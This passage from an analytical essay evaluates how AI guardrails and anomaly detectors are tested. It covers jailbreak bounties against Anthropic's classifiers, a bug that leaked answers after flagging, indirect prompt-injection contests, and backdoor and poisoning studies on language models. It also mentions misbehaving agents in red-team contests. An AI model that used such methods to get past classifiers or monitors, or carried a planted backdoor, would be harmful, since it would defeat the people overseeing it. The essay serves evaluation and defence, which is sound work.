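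The original bounty's results also depend on the bar chosen. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on at least seven, a share of questions similar to the later bar for a high-risk vulnerability. If an answer had to match the unprotected model's full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six even with all their reports combined.

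A grading rubric can be easier to beat than a classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some answers earned points by being very long, and others addressed a milder question than the one Anthropic had set. When the researchers ran a random tenth of the testers' queries through different versions of the system, even the unprotected model gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them, probably because testers had changed what the questions meant. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The two classifiers cut the success rate by a factor of 28 compared with safety training alone, but the improvement would seem much larger to a reader who assumed that an unprotected model would answer every query.

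One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a bug that could let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a break because the classifier had flagged the answer. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found such bugs and recommend testing the whole system.

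### Four versions of the guardrail

The successor paper compares four systems, including a dual classifier that, like the original, has separate classifiers for the input and the output. The exchange classifier replaces both with one model that reads the answer together with the conversation. The two-stage cascade first runs a smaller exchange classifier, which sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

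The last design, which this section calls the probe cascade, uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using the weighted sum

0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a detector's raw score. Cunningham and colleagues had found that the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them catches more attacks than either does alone.

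They tested this on a static set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. They included only testers whose exchanges had never been in the training data, which guards against the kind of contamination Young suspected in public benchmarks. They chose the best weights for each pair of detectors on the same data they used to score the pair, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so this probably inflates the result very little.

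Human testers then attacked all four systems. The relative cost below is the computing power the guardrail uses, on a scale where the dual classifier is 100.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight questions | Relative cost | Production refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual classifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
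| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the 198,000 queries to the probe cascade. These queries come only from accounts where the classifiers refused more than 5% of requests, because some people had apparently joined the bounty to use the model for things other than testing.

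Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the probe cascade uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% of the model's compute for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues proposed for deployment.

### Measuring refusals without refusing anyone

A guardrail could pass any red-team exercise by refusing everything, so the number of breaks means little without the refusal rate. In the original bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, but the prototype being tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and was far too restrictive to deploy. Sharma and colleagues also report an increase in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points. That figure comes from a later system that covered chemical weapons, though a reader of the abstract could easily attribute both results to one system.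 They tested the later system with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them.

Anthropic measured the probe cascade's refusal rate in a shadow deployment. In this setup, a new guardrail scores real traffic and engineers record what it would have blocked, but it doesn't affect what users see. This lets engineers test a threshold on the real mix of requests before it affects customers. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

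The paper's 0.05% counts all flagged queries, including any that were really harmful, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". It is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have refused by mistake. A shadow deployment can't measure the miss rate unless someone searches the unflagged traffic for harmful exchanges. It also can't show how people would react to a refusal. Some would reword a harmless question and set off the guardrail again, which would raise the live rate.

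The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different kinds of measurement. The first is the difference in refusal rate between a guarded and an unguarded model on 5,000 conversations. That difference of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. Anthropic's own version of the dual classifier refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that rate, the probe cascade reduced refusals by about a third, though it refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

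### Does the ranking hold up?

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries and conclude that the probe cascade is the most robust. The table gives the rates per million queries, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts, assuming breaks are rare, independent events.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
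| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual classifier | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe cascade | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. Two rates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little, so it is worth comparing the dual classifier and the probe cascade directly. Between them they had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the probe cascade received 22% of those queries. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the probe cascade. The chance of finding at most one there would be

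0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

Even if the probe cascade were no better than the dual classifier, a result this favourable would occur about one time in seven. The data are compatible with a true rate for the cascade anywhere from under 1% to about 180% of the dual classifier's.

More testing could have settled the matter. If testers had also sent the probe cascade 695,000 queries and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four. The same calculation would then give a probability between 0.01 and 0.03.

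There is somewhat better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The three systems that do this had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the dual classifier (one-sided p-value of about 0.045). This is only suggestive, because the systems were grouped this way after the results were known.

Assuming independence makes all of these figures look more precise than they are. The probe cascade received about 114 queries per hour of work, or one every 32 seconds, so some testers were probably using scripts. A few people with scripts could account for much of the total without trying many different ideas.

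Discovery times don't make the ranking more reliable. The probe cascade's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that every other system had a shorter minimum time. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one. If vulnerabilities took 30 hours to find on average and turned up at a constant rate, the quickest of 13 would take only 30/13 ≈ 2.3 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the amount of testing affects their other measures more than it affects the rate per query.

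The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. In the original bounty, four reports got the model to answer the hardest question and more than 30 got it to answer the easiest, so replacing four of the eight questions could have changed the results a lot in either direction. Practice questions and larger prizes should have helped testers against the two cascades, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Lower rewards for narrow jailbreaks may have led some testers not to report attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which would make the improvement look larger. The guarded model also changed, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much to their comparison of the dual and exchange classifiers, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

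Together, the results show that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its guardrail needs without any visible loss of robustness. The guardrail may also have become more robust, but this is uncertain.

### What the bounty missed

Testers in the bounty found four universal jailbreaks in the dual classifier and none in either cascade. If the systems were equally robust, the chance of all four turning up in the dual classifier would be 37% in a comparison with the probe cascade and 9% in a comparison with the two-stage cascade, which received far more queries than the probe cascade. The absence of universal jailbreaks is therefore stronger evidence of robustness for the two-stage cascade than for the probe cascade.

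Yet experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, where they say the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools but don't give the number of hours or jailbreaks. In an abstract of the paper for the conference ICLR, they call the same system "production-grade" and say, based on more than 560,000 queries, that they "demonstrate protection against universal jailbreaks". That protection did not extend to people with better tools than the bounty's testers had.

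A general objection to such exercises is that people testing for a limited time can make a guardrail seem more secure than it is. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source guardrail with input and output classifiers that reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic misuse. An attack designed for layered guardrails then succeeded 71% of the time with black-box access, and 33% when it was developed without any access to the target. These experiments support the objection only indirectly, because they didn't measure how human testers would have done. The experts' success against the two-stage cascade is more direct evidence.

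AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies enormously. AISI's Xander Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it took about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This is real progress, because an attacker who needs a day of expert work is a smaller problem than one who needs a few minutes. But seven hours of expert work is still much less than the 1,736 hours that the bounty's testers spent on the probe cascade. The systems were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the total hours spent by testers of very different skill are a poor guide to how long the best of them would need.

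A bounty may test a guardrail more harshly than the non-experts that Sharma and colleagues worry about would. Its graders check whether an answer is detailed enough, whereas real attackers would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work. This is reassuring only if experts don't share their jailbreaks, because a non-expert can copy a universal jailbreak from a forum. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms if they concern biological threats.

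### Testing after release

AISI's fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Cunningham and colleagues agree that human red teaming has to continue alongside automated tests, since developers who rely on a limited set of synthetic cases can overfit their guardrail to it. A paid public contest is one way to reach people a developer would not have thought to invite.

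Anthropic's demo in February 2025 was a contest of this kind. Participants had to get through eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in its report shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

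The demo would have produced a clean result if it had stopped after five days. It found a universal jailbreak with less total work than the original bounty, which found none in an estimated 4,720 hours. One success against none is too little evidence to show that a public contest works better. The automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

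Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests continuously on a platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company opened a new version on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money. The contest is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post so that an AI agent will read and obey them. The agent's user is the victim, whereas in Anthropic's bounties the user is the attacker. A good result in the Arena would therefore be little evidence that a guardrail blocks weapons questions, even for the same model.

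Anthropic kept half of its questions fixed, along with its definition of a high-risk vulnerability, so some comparison between systems was possible. Gray Swan planned to release new attack scenarios every week until 2 November. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular scenarios, but a weekly change in the success rate could come from the scenarios as well as from the models.

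A contest's results also depend on who takes part. The best red teamer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, someone a developer might never have recruited. Kahn puts the community at about 15,000 people, based on membership of its chat channel, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill. If future contests produce fewer breaks, it may be partly because there are fewer capable attackers. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new red teamers.

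Public contests are unsuitable for the most dangerous tests. Fredrikson says that every model on the public Arena has guardrails, but that AI companies can also use private arenas, where the models are sometimes unguarded and vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. The contests run in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitors for signs of escape. A human must direct any AI agent used in an attack, and Gray Swan bars participants who ignore an agent that misbehaves. AISI's trouble with unsanctioned actions in July 2026 suggests this rule is sensible.

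### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

In AISI's final step, the developer combines the evidence with the plan for reassessment and argues that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. AISI recommends asking outsiders to criticise this argument, and publishing a version without sensitive details. Outsiders can also gather the evidence themselves.

Anthropic has done part of this. AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI have red-teamed versions of the classifiers. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. But only Anthropic employees wrote the paper that compares the four systems, and Anthropic also set the questions, designed the grading and chose what to count as a high-risk vulnerability.

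Cunningham and colleagues don't say what rate of high-risk vulnerabilities would have led them to reject a system. If they had set a maximum rate in advance, they could also have calculated how much testing they needed. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10 per million queries, the rule of three requires 300,000 queries without a high-risk vulnerability. The probe cascade received 198,000, so finding none would have shown only that the rate was below about 15 per million. Testers found one, which raises the upper limit to about 24 per million.

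## How are anomaly detectors tested?

Anthropic's testers knew what a break would look like because they had eight target questions and a checklist for each. Testers of an anomaly detector have no such list, because anything that departs from normal data counts as an anomaly. No set of examples can cover every anomaly, so the detector's score depends heavily on which ones the tester picks.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested more than a dozen detectors that judge whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. The normal images were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were either house numbers from the SVHN dataset or celebrities' faces from CelebA. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.993 on the house numbers but only 0.796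 on the faces. Glow, which scores an image by its probability under a model of the normal data, got 0.069 on the house numbers, far below the 0.5 expected from chance, and 0.542 on the faces.

The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage, because its developers' method tunes a few settings on a separate sample of the same outliers. An operator who doesn't know what the next anomaly will look like can't tune it this way.

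The mix of anomalies matters too. If a share qᵢ of the test anomalies is of type i, and the detector misses a share mᵢ of that type, then

miss rate = Σᵢ qᵢmᵢ

A detector that misses 1% of gross faults and 60% of subtle ones has an overall miss rate of 6.9% on a test set where 90% of the faults are gross, and 54.1% on one where 90% are subtle. Operators who don't know the mix of faults in their own data can't tell from either figure what miss rate to expect.

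### Synthetic traffic and real networks

Network security researchers ran into this problem early and found that the normal data in a test can be as misleading as the anomalies. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sharing recordings of a real network would have exposed private messages, and nobody could have said for certain which parts were attacks. The laboratory therefore built a network that imitated an Air Force base's, used programs to simulate the users, and launched scripted attacks at known times.

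In the 1998 evaluation, participants had seven weeks of data for training, and the laboratory scored their systems on two more. The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in training, but they missed roughly half of the attacks of new types. The 1999 evaluation included two weeks of attack-free training traffic so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that ten of the 58 attack types were missed by every system.

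McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had never shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and odd but harmless data, and an anomaly detector tested on a simulation without it will seem to raise far fewer false alarms than it would in use. McHugh also criticised the unit of measurement. Ten false alarms a day is a false positive rate of 0.1% on a network with 10,000 harmless daily sessions, but a detector with that rate would raise 1,000 a day on a network with a million.

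Mahoney and Chan later found that the simulation had made some attacks too easy to detect. Every packet of data carries a counter that limits how many machines may forward it. In the 1999 data, two values of this counter appeared only in hostile traffic, because of how the laboratory had generated the attacks. A detector could catch those attacks by checking the counter, even though it had nothing to do with the intrusion. When Mahoney and Chan added real traffic to the data, the anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

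Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for networks while operators used so few. They argued mainly that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector has to recognise things that are absent from its training data, so its normal examples would have to cover everything harmless.

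They give several more reasons why anomaly detection is especially hard on networks. Traffic varies enormously over short periods, so harmless oddities are common. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, and Axelsson's base-rate argument implies that there will be many false alarms. A flag also means only that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Suitable public test data was scarce, so researchers were still using the DARPA sets a decade later.

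Sommer and Paxson recommend applying anomaly detection to a narrow task with a clear threat model, and finding out why a detector flags what it flags instead of only comparing scores. Mahoney and Chan's packet counter is a good example of what such an inspection can reveal.

### Searching for the outliers a detector misses

Researchers test image anomaly detectors on standard data sets. By 2022, several detectors had an AUROC above 0.99 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, so this test could no longer show which was best. Yoon and colleagues still used images of house numbers, but searched for the ones that each detector handled worst.

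They began with a generator g, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. One generator rotates, moves or stretches an existing picture, another changes its colours, and a third is a neural network that draws new house numbers. With f as the detector's anomaly score, the search looks for

min f(g(z)) over all allowed z

which is the outlier that the detector rates as most normal. The searcher sees the scores but nothing of the detector's workings. Each search takes 2,000 steps, and 5,000 searches produce the outliers for one test.

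These are the AUROCs for the six detectors that scored above 0.99 on the original images:

| Detector | Basis of its score | Original house numbers | Worst rotations and shifts | Worst colours | Worst newly drawn numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from normal data in a classifier's features | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SNGP | Uncertainty of a distance-aware network | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
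| ATOM | Classifier trained on hard, altered outliers | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Outlier Exposure | Classifier trained to be unsure about outliers | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ROWL | Classifier with extra background classes | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| CSI | Features learned without labels | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The detectors' AUROCs differed by 0.005 on the original images and by more than 0.7 on the newly generated ones. CSI performed best on the new images, though Yoon and colleagues suspect that it did well on rotations and colours because its training uses similar changes. Its AUROC was only 0.484 when the generator produced faces instead of house numbers.

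The test compares the worst image from each search with ordinary normal images, so the low figures do not mean that the Mahalanobis detector misses most house numbers. If one generated image in 1,000 got past a detector, 2,000 independent tries would find at least one about 86% of the time. The searches also used about 10 million scores per detector, and few outsiders could collect that many unnoticed.

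The searches are perhaps more useful for finding each detector's blind spots. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink or cyan images with high confidence, and another detector repeatedly accepted photos of blonde white women. Detectors of similar design tended to share blind spots, while Outlier Exposure and CSI each caught the other's worst cases. Running two different detectors together might therefore help, although nobody in this study searched for images that fool both.

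Developers make a similar choice of anomalies during training, because many of them show the detector sample outliers. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, work through a simple case. Normal measurements follow a bell curve around 0, real outliers one around a, and training outliers one around a′, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for the training data sets its threshold halfway, at a′/2. If an attacker can move any measurement by ε, and the real and training outliers lie on the same side, then

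false positive rate = 1 − Φ(a′/2 − ε)

miss rate = 1 − Φ(a − a′/2 − ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With a = 3 and ε = 0.5, training outliers at 3 give 16% for both errors. More extreme training outliers, at 5, reduce the false positive rate to 2% but raise the miss rate to 50%.

In this example the owner could undo the damage by resetting the threshold on normal data. That wouldn't work if the real outliers lay on the opposite side of 0, because the detector would score them as more normal than the normal data. Training outliers therefore need to be varied as well as close to normal. Mirzaei and colleagues also took two detectors hardened against attack and replaced the everyday photographs used as training outliers with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both detectors became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from a similar set of photographs,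 especially under attack.

### What should "robust" mean?

People who call an anomaly detector robust often don't make clear what they think it withstands. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks on the classifier that a detector protects from attacks on the detector itself. This matters because the right response to the same kind of image can be opposite in the two cases.

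| Image | Purpose of the alteration | What a robust detector should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Make the protected classifier mislabel it | Flag it |
| Normal | Cause a false alarm | Pass it |
| Anomalous | Make the detector accept it | Flag it |

Suppose a detector flags a photograph of a dog that someone has altered very slightly. A researcher who wants the detector to protect the classifier counts this as a success, while one who worries about false alarms counts it as an error because the picture still shows a dog. To satisfy both, the detector would have to distinguish nearly invisible changes by their purpose.

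Lorenz and colleagues take the first view and examine 16 detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier. They rate none as fully robust and two as partly robust, both of which use the Mahalanobis distance. One of these is the method whose AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.169 in Yoon and colleagues' search for newly drawn house numbers. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different attacks, but the word "robust" alone would badly mislead a buyer.

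Researchers also disagree about how strong an attack a detector should face. Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector tested on a standard set of images altered to fool the classifier. Their roadmap ends with adaptive attacks, but they don't consider resistance to those attacks the ultimate goal for this kind of detector.

Testing a detector on inputs that weren't designed to evade it seems reasonable if it only has to notice natural surprises, such as a warehouse robot's camera meeting an object that was never in its training data, because nobody is adjusting the object to get past the detector. It is a poor standard for a detector used as a security control. An image altered only to fool the classifier comes from an attacker who ignores the detector, like the weakest attacker that Carlini and Wagner tried against ten detectors.

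*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested two leading detectors of the time against attackers with full access to the model. The detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered outliers but missed up to 99.8% of those the attackers had altered. Both detectors relied on the classifier being less confident about unfamiliar images. In one example, the alterations removed this signal by raising the classifier's average confidence on outliers from 0.53 to 1.00.

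### Inspecting factory parts

Industrial inspection is close to the narrow task that Sommer and Paxson recommend. The camera sees one product at a time and the operator knows what a good one looks like. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, test a detector that needs only four pictures of good parts. It divides each picture into small patches, and a pretrained image model turns every patch into an embedding. For a patch p in a new picture, the score is the distance to the most similar patch m in the reference pictures M:

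d(p) = min over m in M of (1 − cos(p, m))

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 1% of patches with the largest distances, or about ten patches out of 1,024. A scratch that covers a few patches can therefore raise the score of a picture that is otherwise perfect.

The attacker in this study has white-box access to the image model and the scoring rule, and knows which parts are defective. They may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The attack pushes the scores of good parts up and those of defective parts down.

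Khan and Krawczyk then add two defences to the detector. It scores several slightly shifted copies of the picture and takes the median for each region, and a small network is meant to remove the effect of any alteration from the embeddings. The adaptive attack takes both defences into account. The table gives AUROC on three collections of industrial pictures as a percentage, where 50% is chance.

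| Condition | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original detector, clean pictures | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Original detector, standard attack | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| Hardened detector, clean pictures | 97.7% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| Hardened detector, standard attack | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Hardened detector, adaptive attack | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |

The hardening helps, because without it the attack makes good parts look worse than defective ones. But Khan and Krawczyk's claim that the defence holds under adaptive attack is generous. If the scores of good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 97.7% means that catching 95% of defects requires rejecting about 12% of good parts. At 67.1%, it requires rejecting about 85% of them, which would be unworkable in any factory.

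The true worst case is probably even lower, because on VisA the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the standard one. As described earlier, this is a warning sign that an attack is weak.

The averages also combine very different results for different products. With a single reference picture and the standard attack, the hardened detector's AUROC was 65.1% overall, but 99.7% on leather and 27.0% on screws, so the overall figure would be of little use to a screw factory.

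It is unclear who would carry out this attack, because the attacker has to change the digital picture between the camera and the detector, and someone with that access could probably substitute a picture of a good part. Khan and Krawczyk leave changes to the physical object for future work. The reported AUROC is also for attacks that alter pictures of both good and defective parts, but a supplier trying to get defective parts past inspection would have no reason to alter pictures of good ones. The 67.1% is best read as the result of a stress test at a stated level of difficulty, and is weak evidence of how many defective parts a saboteur could get past inspection.

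### Finding tampered models

Some detectors check whole models for backdoors, also called trojans. Testers of these detectors can't collect many real cases, so they have to make their own. The largest such effort was TrojAI, which began in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

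TrojAI assumes a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has no access to the training data. NIST produced 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks for cybersecurity to language models with 9 billion parameters. A trojan's trigger might be a patch in a picture or a phrase in a text. The programme also studied backdoors in a model's weights or architecture.

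Research teams received some models for practice and submitted their detectors as software. NIST ran the detectors on hidden test models, using machines cut off from the internet. It withheld these models because people might have examined them by hand, and the aim was automatic detection. The public leaderboard ranked detectors by measures such as AUROC. NIST also ran submissions on the practice models to see how much of a detector's performance came from overfitting to those models.

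Even with full control over the models, the testers struggled to define a false positive. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two kinds of road sign behaves much like one with a backdoor. So does a well-trained model when someone finds a patch that fools it. NIST therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to such patches, so that a backdoor would stand out. This made the test of backdoor detection fairer, but models on the open market are presumably less accurate and less resistant, so a detector would raise more false alarms on them.

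Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model learns on its own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags one is wrong according to NIST's labels, but the warning might still be useful to the buyer.

Most detection relied on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and worked best on small models when comparable clean models were available for reference, but the oddities became too faint in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power and was arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without a lot of new work, and Reese and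 colleagues call language models an unsolved problem.

There is also less evidence on language models. One round in 2024 had only 12 hidden models. If six had backdoors, the AUROC was based on just 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and a detector guessing at random would have scored 0.75 or more about 9% of the time. A round later that year had 136 hidden models, which allows much firmer conclusions.

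About half of TrojAI's test models had backdoors, presumably a far higher share than on any real market. When backdoors are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections, so a buyer would need a second, slower examination of a flagged model before rejecting the supplier.

TrojAI's rounds were meant to get harder, and NIST varied the models to learn what makes a backdoor difficult to find. This design is closer to a stress test than to a red-team exercise. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2022, gave attackers a larger role. In one track, participants tried to tell clean networks from tampered ones, and the organisers scored them by AUROC. In another, participants planted the backdoors themselves and did well if the organisers' detectors missed their networks.

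Mazeika, Zou and colleagues (2022), some of whom organised the competition, report related experiments in *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* Their attacker has full control of training, as a dishonest supplier would, but doesn't need to know which detector the buyer will use. They made tampered networks resemble clean ones, which reduced the performance of a wide range of detectors while the triggers kept working. This also made it harder to work out what a backdoor did once it was found. Detectors had therefore done well against ordinary backdoors partly because the attackers weren't trying to hide them.

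The 2023 competition moved to language models. Participants knew which harmful outputs the organisers had planted, and they had to find the triggers for them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a recall score of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering the planted triggers exactly, was no better than sampling plausible sentences could achieve. The paper also notes that intended triggers are hard to tell from unintended ones, which is the natural-trojan problem again.

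### Attack, drift and contamination

In all of these tests someone works against the detector, but a detector can also fail because normal data changes or because anomalies get into the data used to define normal. Each of these causes needs its own experiment, because a tester who mixes them can't tell the owner what to repair.

| Stress | What the tester varies | What the tester holds fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
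| Attack | The inputs, in response to the detector | The detector and its training data |
| Natural drift | The normal data, by date, place or conditions | The detector and the types of anomaly |
| Contamination | The anomalies hidden in the training data | The test cases |

Khan and Krawczyk's experiment is an example of stress from an attack. Drift can also do harm, even with no attacker. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a new camera or a software update raises every score by 1, the false positive rate rises to about 9%. If it lowers every score by 1 instead, false alarms nearly stop, which may look like an improvement. But the detector would then miss 25% of anomalies of a type that used to score 4 on average, up from 5%.

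The most direct way to measure drift is to train on older data and test on newer data. Drăgoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) did this in *AnoShift* with ten years of network traffic. The detectors got worse as the gap between training and test data widened, and several did worse than chance on the last years. A random split of the same data would not have shown this decline, because every year would have appeared in the training data.

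Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) made a harder successor to the industrial inspection dataset MVTec-AD. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* includes test pictures taken under changed lighting, so testers can compare a detector's performance on the same products under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The leading detectors averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they outline defects. The dataset's small and transparent objects also contribute to that figure, so it doesn't reflect the effect of changed lighting alone.

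Contamination is harder to notice because it corrupts the reference data that defines normal. Khan and Krawczyk's detector counts a patch as normal if it resembles any patch in the reference pictures. If one of those pictures showed a defective part, any identical defect would have a distance of zero and pass as normal. Adding a thousand good pictures wouldn't help, since the detector measures distance only to the nearest match.

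In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. Although these models were not anomaly detectors, both cases suggest that a tester should vary the number of bad examples as well as their share of the training data.

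An attacker can also contaminate a detector's baseline gradually. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learns normal traffic volumes on a large network and retrains regularly. Adding moderate amounts of extra traffic over several weeks substantially improved an attacker's chance of going unnoticed later.

How far such an attack can go depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Imagine a detector that keeps a moving average of recent behaviour, and accepts and learns from anything within a distance r of it. The attacker contributes a share s of the data, always at the edge of what the detector accepts, while everyone else stays at the original average. For s below one half, the two influences balance when the average has moved by

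s·r / (1 − s)

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can move the average by no more than 0.11r. If the attacker controls more than half, the average keeps moving until the detector rejects ordinary behaviour and accepts the attacker's. An account-level monitor that learns each user's habits is the most vulnerable, because the user supplies all of the data.

The owner could prevent this by freezing the baseline, but then the detector can't follow natural drift, and false alarms will rise. A detector that updates itself therefore needs a test that combines drift and contamination. The tester can feed it several months of real, changing data, then repeat the run with a small, slowly growing share of anomalies mixed in. Any increase in the miss rate in the second run is due to contamination, since the drift was the same in both.

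## How long does a test result stay valid?

An anomaly detector that keeps retraining gradually becomes different from the tested version. Chatbot guardrails also change, usually in steps, when the developer retrains a classifier or puts a new model behind it. Even an unchanged guardrail can become easier to beat as attackers learn.

Cunningham and colleagues published their results for the probe cascade in January 2026. A month later AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs only black-box access. It became the strongest attack of its kind, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A good test result from January is therefore weak evidence of how a system would fare against this attack, which most testers didn't have until February.

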